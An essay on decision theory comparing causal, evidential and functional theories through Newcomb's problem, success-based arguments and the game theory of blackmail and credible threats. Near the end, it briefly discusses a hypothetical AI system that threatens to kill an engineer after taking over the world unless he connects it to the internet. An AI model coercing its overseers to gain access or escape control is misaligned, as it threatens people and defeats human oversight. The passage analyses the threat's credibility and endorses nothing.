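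Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, present the reply as an objection to comparing all one-boxers with all two-boxers. Two-boxers do better among people who walk into a room containing only $1,000, and also among people who walk into a room containing $1,001,000. One-boxers tend to walk into rooms with more money, but a causal decision theorist considers this irrelevant.

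Wells supports the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers become far richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them leaves behind $1,000 they could have taken. Wells then imagines that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, and argues that one-boxers in that problem are also richer only because of the property the predictor detects.

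The analogy is imperfect because players in Bluecomb know their own eye color, so taking one box gives them no new evidence about the million. Even an evidential agent would therefore take both, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice is very good evidence about the million. Bluecomb shows that people can get rich because of their opportunities and despite their choices, but a one-boxer can still deny that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

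In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a measure of success that a two-boxer could accept, through a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe concludes that rationality shows in the wealth people create by choosing, not in the wealth they end up with. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers have an average of $901,000 in front of them and leave $1,000 behind, while two-boxers have an average of $101,000 and take it all. Chloe compares the one-boxer to an heir who invests badly but is still rich.

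Greene's point is more vivid in a version of the problem by Joyce, which she quotes. On Friday the predictor pays $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expects you to refuse a gift of $1,000 on Monday. When he offers you the $1,000 on Monday, it is hard to see what refusing it would achieve.

Erica uses another game to show a drawback of Chloe's standard. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if he expected the player to take X. He is right 90% of the time, so people who take X average $10 and people who take Y always get $20. Chloe takes X because, by her measure, taking X passes up $10 on average, while taking Y passes up $70, since X then probably contains $100. She can foresee that she will average half as much as Erica, and this time she cannot say that her choice is better whatever the predictor did.

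### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could rig a problem against a good theory. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible way to choose, but its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Their success would be no reason to think the theory correct. A causal decision theorist can argue that Newcomb's problem favors EDT and FDT in the same way.

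Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for what she expects them to do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Greene agrees that people are rewarded because they are predicted to take one box, not because they are predicted to be irrational. He thinks that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up worse off in this case.

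Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. It would be unfair to pay people for following EDT, to pay them because they would take both boxes in some other game, or to punish everyone who would take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

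Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness formally. Suppose that someone has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The functional agent always loses this game, while causal and evidential agents might win. The rules concern only what players do, but the game is intuitively unfair to the functional agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare the functional agent's result with a causal agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a copy of the causal agent. They do not know how to find such counterparts for unfair problems in general.

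The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, sees a deeper difficulty in the idea of a "fair" problem, one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behavior. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks what "depends" means here. A causal decision theorist can say that the payout in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control, so the problem is unfair. If dependence means correlation, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz concludes that FDT does best in fair problems only if "depends" is read in a way that suits FDT.

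He is right that this definition cannot serve as a neutral test, because applying it requires a view about dependence, which is what the theories disagree about. But the reply to the alphabetical case still holds. Newcomb's predictor does not reward agents for following a particular theory, and a causal agent that had bound itself in advance to take one box would also get the million.

### Why dominance does not settle it

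Dominance, which two-boxers might prefer to rely on, is no more neutral a test than winnings, because each theory has its own version of it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional version, one act dominates another if switching the output of the agent's procedure to the first act is sometimes better and never worse, when everything that depends on the procedure is allowed to vary with it. Two-boxing does not dominate in this sense. In their evidential version, an act dominates if it has the higher conditional expectation, so refraining "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. This is a loose use of the word, because it compares two averages instead of comparing the acts state by state. Still, Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, also accept that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard.

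Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers get in practice. This standard also requires choosing which agents to compare. Functional agents do far better than causal ones among everyone who faces the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz observes that causal agents do better by $1,000 among those who see a full box.

### Judging theories by their success

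Greene defends comparing everyone. He likens a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who has to decide what to vary and what to control. Varying only the act, as in the randomized trial that MacDermott and colleagues describe, favors taking both boxes by $1,000. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory people use and lets the predictions change accordingly, people whose theory recommends one-boxing get about $1,000,000 and the others get about $1,000. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about which experiment to run.

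He favors varying the theory. False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can keep people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to count rationality as one more obstacle. If we remove all the other differences, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. He calls theories built on this idea "success-first".

Greene follows the reasoning of the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and if they pick at random they win half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads", so pairs match much more often than that. Schelling inferred that the rule that works best is rational because it works best, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

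Greene does not count success in problems that reward or punish people for the theory they follow, just as a drug trial would prove nothing if someone poisoned all the patients who took the drug. His approach does not vindicate EDT either, because EDT's followers end up poor when both boxes are transparent. He also criticizes earlier success-first theories. For example, Edward McClennen's "resolute" chooser sticks to plans it has already made, which does not help an agent that first hears of the prediction when it is offered the boxes.

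Schwarz, answering from the causal side, agrees that an engineer designing an agent should ask which theory would earn it the most over its lifetime. But he does not think the engineer's answer settles what the agent should do when facing the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes preparing for a choice from making it. Before the prediction, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly but still chooses correctly given the situation. The position is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that a sensible person would train herself to choose irrationally.

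Judging by success does not always favor FDT either. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so a functional agent has children and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father has none and lives a better life. Greene's experiment seems to favor the causal agent too, because Greene counts only effects that come after an agent could have adopted a theory, and the father chose before the son existed.

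### Other games, other winners

If a predictor could make the followers of any theory poor, the two-boxers' poverty would prove little. Lewis tried to show that a predictor could do this, but failed. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking both boxes is irrational by those standards, two-boxers will find the million and one-boxers will not. But then taking both is rational by evidential standards, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that one-boxing is irrational leads to a similar contradiction. Lewis concluded that the debate was "a standoff", since each side could consistently keep its own view of what the money proved.

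His result covers a single choice by an agent that knows the rules. Wells found a two-step game in which evidential agents do worse. A coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or, foolishly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor who knows the box's contents forecasts whether the player will pay for it. If the box holds the check and she forecasts that the player will take it for free, she turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and she forecasts that the player will pay, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light. Before choosing, the player can look at the light or pay $2,000 not to see it.

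Suppose the predictor is perfect. An evidential agent that looks at the light will always go on to pay for the box:

| Light | Expected value of paying for the box | Expected value of taking it free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

The evidential agent foresees this, so it pays the $2,000 to avoid looking at the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determines the box's contents before the predictor acts, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference.

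Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, objects that the two agents do not face the same choice at the first step, because they expect to choose differently later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that this objection would also defeat the original argument against two-boxing. One-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one, so they do not start with the same beliefs either.

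Weatherson's own game avoids the objection. A player sees the result of a coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted the player's plan, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

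Everyone says "up" on heads. On tails, an evidential agent says "down" because it expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, for a payoff of 44. But its announcements reveal how the coin landed, so it gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall. An agent that follows Gallow's version of CDT says "up" both times, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and the agent averages 127.

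Some other versions of CDT recommend "down" on tails, so this result doesn't support causal theories in general. Weatherson also doesn't think it shows that Gallow's theory is right. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the evidential agent would have the higher average, although both agents would make the same choices as before. The prize is available only on heads, where the agents agree, and neither considers it when deciding on tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently appeal to average winnings, but he leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can.

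Average winnings can show which theory is more profitable to follow in a particular environment, if we specify whom we are comparing and what opportunities each of them had. But if someone did as well as possible in the situation she faced, average winnings cannot show that she chose irrationally, and success in one problem does not make a theory better in general. The evidence against a theory is stronger if its followers have the same opportunities as everyone else and still foreseeably give money away. If blackmailers single out causal agents, those agents will be poorer on average, which is a good reason not to be known as one. It does not settle whether a target should refuse to pay once the threat has arrived.

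## How can a predictor take money from a causal agent by threatening harm?

Once a threat has arrived, a causal agent pays if the demand is smaller than the harm. A blackmailer who can foresee this can expect to be paid. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case called Mechanical Blackmail, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, even she cannot stop it, and it stops only if the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours.

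The blackmailer wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she proceeds in this order:

1. She predicts whether the target would pay on receiving a blackmail letter. In the basic version she is never wrong.
2. If she expects a refusal, she does nothing. If she expects payment, she starts the program, which automatically sends the letter.
3. The target reads the letter and either pays or refuses.
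4. If the target pays, the program stops. If not, it publishes the information.

Her caution makes sense because she gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses. Starting the program is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of payment is above 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%.

### Why the causal agent pays

When the letter arrives, the program is already running, and nothing the target does now can change that. The causal agent compares the effects of its two acts:

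- Pay: lose $1,000
- Refuse: lose $1,000,000

Paying is $999,000 better, so the agent pays. The blackmailer did the same sum beforehand, which is why she started the program.

When a causal agent imagines refusing, it changes only what the refusal would cause, so it imagines the program still running. It knows that it received the letter because it is the kind of agent that pays. Before the forecast, it would gladly have committed to refusing. It still pays, because the payment itself did not cause the threat and refusing now would not undo the forecast.

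The program never publishes anything about a causal agent, so the blackmailer collects $1,000 without suffering any harm. She could also ask for much more, because the agent compares the demand only with the damage and would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

In an earlier version of the case, Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, the demand is much larger. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks, and a researcher who has obtained its source code can predict its behavior perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and only a payment of $100 million will keep it from activating. She is very risk-averse and releases it only if she is quite sure the system will pay. A system that follows CDT loses $100 million.

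### Why the evidential agent pays too

An evidential agent pays the blackmailer, even though it takes only one box in the original Newcomb's problem. It takes its observations as given, and once it has the letter, refusing is a sign that it will lose $1,000,000, while paying is a sign that it will lose only $1,000. Before the letter came, learning that it would refuse would have been good news, because the blackmailer would probably have left it alone, but the letter's arrival rules that out.

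If the blackmailer is infallible, receiving a letter and then refusing to pay has probability zero, so the evidential agent can't evaluate refusing, and it also pays in this case.

### What the functional agent compares

A functional agent that receives the letter considers what would follow from each thing its procedure might return when given a letter as input:

- If it returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly sends the letter. The agent loses $1,000.
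- If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly does nothing. The agent loses nothing.

The second world is better, so the agent refuses. As with the transparent boxes, the worlds it imagines can differ from what it has seen.

The agent therefore judges refusing, oddly, by a world in which it receives no letter and so never refuses anything. Schwarz objects that this world cannot be what would happen if the agent refused, because the agent does not refuse in it. He recommends restating the theory so that the agent supposes that FDT returns "refuse" in this problem, not that the agent itself refuses. This makes the calculation coherent, but it does not show that an agent holding a letter should rely on it.

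If the blackmailer is infallible, a functional agent never receives a letter. What the agent would do with one still matters, because the blackmailer's forecast depends on it. Refusing can leave the agent worse off only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly threatens a target who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.1%. The table shows the average total losses for 10,000 functional agents that the blackmailer considers threatening.

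| Chance that she threatens a refuser | Loss if all refuse | Loss if all pay | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1.1 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $9 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $11 million | $10 million | Pay |
| 1% | $100 million | $10 million | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09% as an example of an error rate at which a functional agent refuses to pay. They then say the agent would pay at 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since a lower error rate makes refusing more attractive.

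The last row is more surprising. Newcomb's predictor is usually said to be right 99% of the time, but a functional agent would pay a blackmailer who wrongly threatened 1% of refusers, just as a causal agent would. FDT therefore tells agents to refuse in this case only if the blackmailer is extremely good at recognizing refusers.

In general, a functional agent refuses if *e* is less than the demand divided by the damage. In Counterfactual Blackmail that ratio is two-thirds, so refusing is better even against a very poor forecaster. In Schwarz's version, the target can escape ruin by paying $1. If we value ruin at $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A reader correctly commented on Schwarz's post that FDT would recommend paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer was fallible. Schwarz agreed that it might, but replied,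 also correctly, that the blackmailer could be fallible and still reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1.

The same rule limits how much a blackmailer can take. A causal agent will pay up to the full damage, however badly the blackmailer forecasts. A functional agent will pay only up to *e* times the damage, or $10,000 if the damage is $1,000,000 and *e* is 1%. These figures ignore the chance that the blackmailer mistakenly spares someone who would have paid, but including it makes little difference. If both mistakes are equally likely, the threshold in Mechanical Blackmail falls from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

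The losses behind these averages are also unevenly distributed. At an error rate of 0.09%, about nine of the 10,000 refusers receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, while the rest lose nothing. The nine know that the blackmailer misjudged them, and they refuse anyway. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) describes someone in their position. Two people who can read each other's dispositions live on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim escapes enslavement by becoming a person who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Although the victim's disposition was worth acquiring, acting on it now will kill them both.

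### How the letter corresponds to the visible box

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional agent refuses to pay for the same reason that it takes one box when both boxes are transparent. The two problems match step by step:

| | Transparent boxes | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What she predicts | Whether the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box | Whether the target would pay $1,000 on seeing a letter |
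| What she does if so | Fills the box | Starts the program |
| What the agent sees | A full box | The letter |
| Better act, given what it sees | Take both boxes and gain $1,000 | Pay and save $999,000 |
| Result of predictably doing this | The box is usually empty | The letter usually arrives |

Like the visible box, the letter reveals the forecast before the agent acts. Suppose instead that the agent had to decide whether to wire the $1,000 without knowing if the program was running, and that the blackmailer had predicted this decision. An evidential agent would keep its money, since keeping it would be a sign that the blackmailer had left it alone. For a causal agent, neither act would dominate, unlike in the original Newcomb's problem, and it would wire the money only if it thought the program had more than a 0.1% chance of running. Its choice would therefore depend on what it expected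 to do. If it expected to pay, it would think the program was probably running and would pay, whereas if it expected not to pay, it would think the program was probably not running and would keep its money.

As with the transparent boxes, an FDT agent refuses to pay because it chooses its policy before looking. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent choosing in advance between "always pay" and "never pay" would choose never to pay. An updateless causal agent therefore refuses too, while a functional agent that first updated on the letter would pay.

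Parfit's story of the driver in the desert has the same structure, but with a rescue instead of a threat. The driver helps only people who would pay her, just as the blackmailer threatens only people who would pay. A functional agent therefore pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, while a causal agent does the reverse. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a driver who is right only 70% of the time about whether a passenger will pay. People who would pay still have a smaller expected loss, $300,700 compared with $700,000 for those who wouldn't.

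By Topper's formulas, taking one box when both are transparent is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing to pay is the better policy only if the predictor is right about refusers more than 99.9% of the time. The second threshold is higher because refusing risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, while taking one box gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000.

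Evidence that functional agents do well with transparent boxes may not apply to blackmail. Topper simulated a population of 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional. Each faced two transparent boxes, one holding 1,000 units of utility and the other possibly holding 10,000. The predictor was right 99% of the time, and agents who earned more were more likely to reproduce. Functional agents soon took over the population. But in Mechanical Blackmail with a 99% accurate blackmailer, both kinds of agent would pay, so neither would have an advantage.

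### What the result depends on

Refusing protects a functional agent only if the blackmailer's forecast depends on how the agent decides. Suppose she can't tell payers from refusers, but believes that more than 99.9% of people pay, and so threatens everyone. The functional agent then expects the letter whether it pays or refuses, so it pays. The same happens if she forecasts accurately from something unrelated to the agent's reasoning, such as its age, much as a Newcomb predictor might rely on a gene.

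She must also spare the people she expects to refuse. If she deliberately threatens 1% of them, whether from spite or to frighten others, the functional agent's calculation is the same as if she had threatened them by mistake, and the agent pays. She may then have a reason to threaten some refusers deliberately, if targets know she does this and pay as a result.

The machine makes the threat credible because it acts on a refusal without any further decision by the blackmailer. If she had to publish the information herself after a refusal, she would lose $1,000,000 and gain nothing. If a causal target were certain that she would therefore back down, it would refuse, and she would have no reason to threaten it. But if she would publish anyway with probability *c*, refusing has an expected cost of *c* × $1,000,000, so the target pays if *c* is above 0.1%. The machine raises *c* to 1, though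 a blackmailer may have other ways to make a threat credible.

The case also assumes that the target cares only about the money. Schwarz notes that a causal agent with a vengeful streak would refuse too, and that blackmailers would rarely target it. With these stakes, the agent would have to value defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000 to refuse.

Finally, the target must not expect similar threats in the future. Schwarz stipulates this in his version, so that refusing cannot signal anything to later blackmailers. Without this assumption, even a causal agent may have reason to refuse, because paying now could cause more threats later. The strength of this reason again depends on the stakes. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing would be better only if paying led to at least 1,000 further demands of $1,000. In Counterfactual Blackmail, one further demand would be enough, since paying twice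 would cost $200 million and refusing costs $150 million.

If threats can recur, then, a refusal no longer shows which theory the target follows. Topper compares being predicted to having a reputation. In repeated dealings, an agent's actions affect how others treat it later. If others can partly read its intentions, its plans affect how they treat it now, even if they will never meet again. A causal agent deciding whether to pay considers only the later effects.

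## What advantage does the blackmailer need?

The blackmailer's own decision theory hardly matters in Mechanical Blackmail, because she has no decisions left to make once the program is running. So although a causal agent pays and a functional agent may not, the case doesn't show that blackmailers succeed by following a better decision theory than their targets. To see what advantage she needs, we can remove the program and suppose that both sides follow CDT.

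### Two causal agents who cannot commit

Stuart Armstrong's post *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units of utility if it became public. The Baron demands a payment that would move 10 units from her to him. She pays or refuses, and he then reveals the affair or keeps silent.

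| | Baron reveals | Baron keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| Countess pays | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron 10, Countess −10 |
| Countess refuses | Baron −100, Countess −100 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

The Baron is 100 better off keeping silent whatever the Countess has done. If he can't commit to anything, he will keep silent even after a refusal. The Countess can work this out, so she refuses and loses nothing. Even if the Baron meant the threat when he made it, that doesn't help him, because he'll have no reason to carry it out once she has refused.

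CDT puts an agent at a disadvantage both when making threats and when receiving them. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, targets might ignore a CDT agent that can't commit to its threats, but the same agent would give in to a credible threat from someone else.

Game theorists describe the Baron's problem in terms of Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, the Baron always keeps silent and the Countess refuses to pay. In another, he plans to reveal the affair only if she refuses, and she pays. She can't do better against his plan, because paying costs her 10 instead of 100. He can't do better either, because her payment earns him 10, the most he can get, and he never has to reveal the affair, which would be costly for him.

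The second equilibrium rests on a bluff. Subgame perfection rules it out by requiring each player's plan to be best from every point the game could reach, including those the plan prevents it from reaching. Revealing the affair is not the Baron's best choice after a refusal, so only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect. A threat is credible in this sense if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

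Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why game theorists were slow to study this problem. John von Neumann had argued that any game played over time could be reduced to a single stage in which the players simultaneously choose complete plans. This reduction hides the difference between a plan the Baron would carry out and one he would abandon. Schelling's 1960 book on conflict drew attention to timing and commitment, and Reinhard Selten and others then developed the theory to analyze them.

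### Can a blackmailer earn a reputation?

Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) shows why it is hard for a blackmailer with many targets to justify carrying out the threat against the first one who refuses in order to become credible to the rest. A chain has stores in 20 towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

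In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market. The 19th competitor knows that a price war could not deter the 20th, so it enters too, and the chain shares again. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain shares every market and earns 40 in total.

Yet if the chain planned to fight in the first 17 towns, and this scared off all 17 competitors, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them entered and the chain fought every one, it would earn 41. Selten accepted that the backward argument was correct game theory, but thought that deterrence made sense by the standards people actually use. The backward argument also requires the competitors to be certain of the chain's payoffs. If they see even a small chance that it enjoys price wars, an early price war can be worth its cost because it makes that seem more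 likely.

The Baron would be in a similar position if he had a long series of lovers to blackmail. Making an example of one would cost him 100, and each payment brings in 10, so it would be worthwhile only if it led to more than ten later payments that he wouldn't otherwise have received.

Myerson shows that a threat based on a relationship can be credible even between two players who are certain of each other's payoffs. In his example, they first play a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 20 by being aggressive toward a friendly partner. They then play a game with two equilibria, one where both are friendly and get 50 each and one where both are aggressive and get 20 each. Each player can threaten to be aggressive in the second game if the other is aggressive in the first. A player who is aggressive in the first game then gains 20 there but loses 30 in the second. Carrying out the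 threat is also rational, because a player who expects aggression in the second game does best to be aggressive too. The chain store can't make this kind of threat credible because sharing is its only rational response in the last town, whatever happened earlier.

### Making a threat believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed that people who make such threats have no incentive to carry them out but may have a strong incentive to bind themselves to do so, because they never have to carry out a threat that works.

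He used the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 to show how binding oneself can help. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him more than $20,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

But the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The same weakness would undermine a bet made by the Baron. Suppose he agrees to forfeit 150 units if he keeps silent after a refusal. He would then prefer to reveal the affair and lose 100. Since the third party would then collect nothing, they should agree to cancel the bet for a small fee, which the Baron would gladly pay. A Countess who foresees this will refuse. The Baron needs a third party he can't negotiate with, or an agent who wouldn't be harmed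 by the scandal and whose own salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat.

Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the same problem in March 1959. His *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four techniques for making a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was irrational. Schelling similarly observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. If a reputation for bad reasoning can make a threat plausible, a superior decision theory does not seem essential to blackmail.

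As in Mechanical Blackmail, the victim doesn't have to be certain that the threat is real. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, illustrates Ellsberg's idea of a "critical risk" with a robbery from the lectures. In December 1958 a "little old lady" passed a New York bank teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face, and put a glass of colorless liquid on his ledge. He handed over $3,420. Suppose that complying does him 20 units of damage, while resisting does 100 if she carries out the threat and none if she doesn't. He should comply if he thinks she is more than 20/100, or 20%, likely to carry it out. The Countess's critical risk is 10/100, so the Baron only has to convince her that he is more than 10% likely to reveal the affair.

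### The Baron's four tactics

Armstrong gives the Baron the power to commit himself. He can choose a tactic, which is a policy stating what he will do if the Countess pays and what he will do if she refuses. There are four:

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep silent | Refuse (0, not −110) | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Refuse (−100, not −110) | −100 |
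| Not-a-word | Keep silent | Keep silent | Refuse (0, not −10) | 0 |
| Blackmail | Keep silent | Reveal | Pay (−10, not −100) | 10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail, and the Countess pays. It might seem that he has to predict her prediction of his prediction, and so on forever. He avoids this by assuming, whenever he considers a tactic, that she would know he had adopted it. Armstrong writes the two procedures as short programs that can read each other's code. The Baron's program works as follows:

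1. Check that the Countess would accept his tactic as a fixed fact.
2. Run her program on each of the four tactics and note the outcome.
3. Adopt the tactic with the highest utility for him.

The Countess's program is simpler:

1. If she already knows the Baron's tactic, accept it as fixed. If not, run his program until it produces one.
2. Compare paying and refusing, given that tactic, and choose the better.

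These programs predict each other correctly, but Armstrong warns that they are incomplete and might run forever against other opponents.

Because this Countess always pays, the Baron never suffers his own losses from a scandal. He could also threaten to burn down his palace, and he would never have to do it. In *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Armstrong applies the method to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can also use nuclear weapons. The Baron commits to defecting if the Countess cooperates and to launching a nuclear strike if she does anything else. She cooperates as long as she would rather be cheated than bombed.

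The Baron's losses do matter if the Countess might refuse. Let *r* be the probability that she refuses despite his commitment. Blackmail is then worth 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*, to him. Keeping quiet is worth 0, so blackmail pays only if *r* is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. In general, the limit is the demand divided by the demand plus the blackmailer's loss from carrying out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money, and demands $1,000 not to. Carrying out the threat costs her so little that making it would be profitable even if nearly two-thirds of her targets refused.

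The Baron might also do better with a threat that he would not be certain to carry out. Suppose he uses a device that reveals the affair after only 11% of refusals, chosen at random. This is just above the Countess's critical risk, so she should still pay. His average loss from a refusal falls from 100 to 11, and the threat is profitable as long as *r* is below 10/21, or about 48%. However, he would have to convince her that the risk was really 11%, and a target who slightly underestimated it would refuse.

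### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". One agent has this vantage over another if it chooses its policy by working out how the other would respond to each option, while the other treats that policy as a fact it can't influence.

Two agents can't hold this position over each other. If the Countess held it too, the Baron would have to accept her policy as fixed, but he chooses a tactic by considering how each option would change her choice. Armstrong calls his version of this argument "a lie" because it leaves out tedious qualifications. For example, the Countess may imagine the Baron choosing differently, provided both know that this will never affect her decision.

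Someone else could have the advantage over the Baron. Armstrong imagines that the Countess's brother, the Archduke, threatens to shoot the Baron if he adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic. The Baron has to take this threat as given when he chooses, so blackmail is no longer his best option. The payoffs alone don't determine who gets to be the blackmailer. A reader commented that, since the scandal would hurt both equally, the Countess could pay and then blackmail the Baron to get her money back.

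Armstrong argues that Newcomb's predictor also has an epistemic advantage over the agent. The agent can't adopt a policy that depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box, such as "take both boxes if the predictor uses that rule, and one if she doesn't". It has to accept her rule and choose.

The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out a difference between the two cases. An agent that reasoned like Armstrong's Countess would take the predictor's rule as fixed, compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and take one box. A causal agent also holds fixed whatever is already in the box, so it takes both. Holding the past fixed makes no such difference with the Baron, because he acts after the Countess does. The scandal would be an ordinary effect of her refusal, so a causal Countess pays.

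As another reader argued, the word "epistemic" is misleading. Each program can read the other's code and predict its choice, so the Baron doesn't have better knowledge than the Countess. He wins because of how she uses what she knows. Yudkowsky commented that the model applies only to a Countess designed in a particular way, and that she could instead refuse to pay no matter what the Baron does. Another objection was that Armstrong had assumed away the hardest part of the problem, which is how anyone credibly commits to doing something they would rather not do.

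### Prediction, timing and commitment

In Armstrong's model, the Baron can predict the Countess, fix his policy before she chooses, and bind himself to it. These advantages are easy to confuse because he has all of them at once.

Accurate prediction helps the blackmailer decide whom to threaten. Suppose that 80% of targets would pay and 20% would refuse. If he threatens everyone and is committed to following through, he loses 12 units per target on average, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Now suppose he correctly classifies 90% of the payers and 90% of the refusers. Out of 100 people, he threatens 72 who pay and 2 who refuse, and gains 720 − 200 = 520 units. But if he couldn't commit, even with a perfect model of the Countess he would learn only that she was going to call his bluff.

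Being easy to predict can be an advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites an argument that the worse predictor benefits because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. It also describes an AI system that tells an engineer, Bob, that unless he connects it to the internet, it will kill him after it takes over the world. The system may be able to predict Bob far better than he can predict it, but it's unclear how it could make the threat credible, since killing him would gain it nothing once it had taken over.

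The Baron acts last but fixes his policy first, which makes him what economists call a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a strategy and lets the other side respond. Schelling illustrates the advantage by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there gets the best terms the other side would accept. But if the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A player benefits from committing first only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own.

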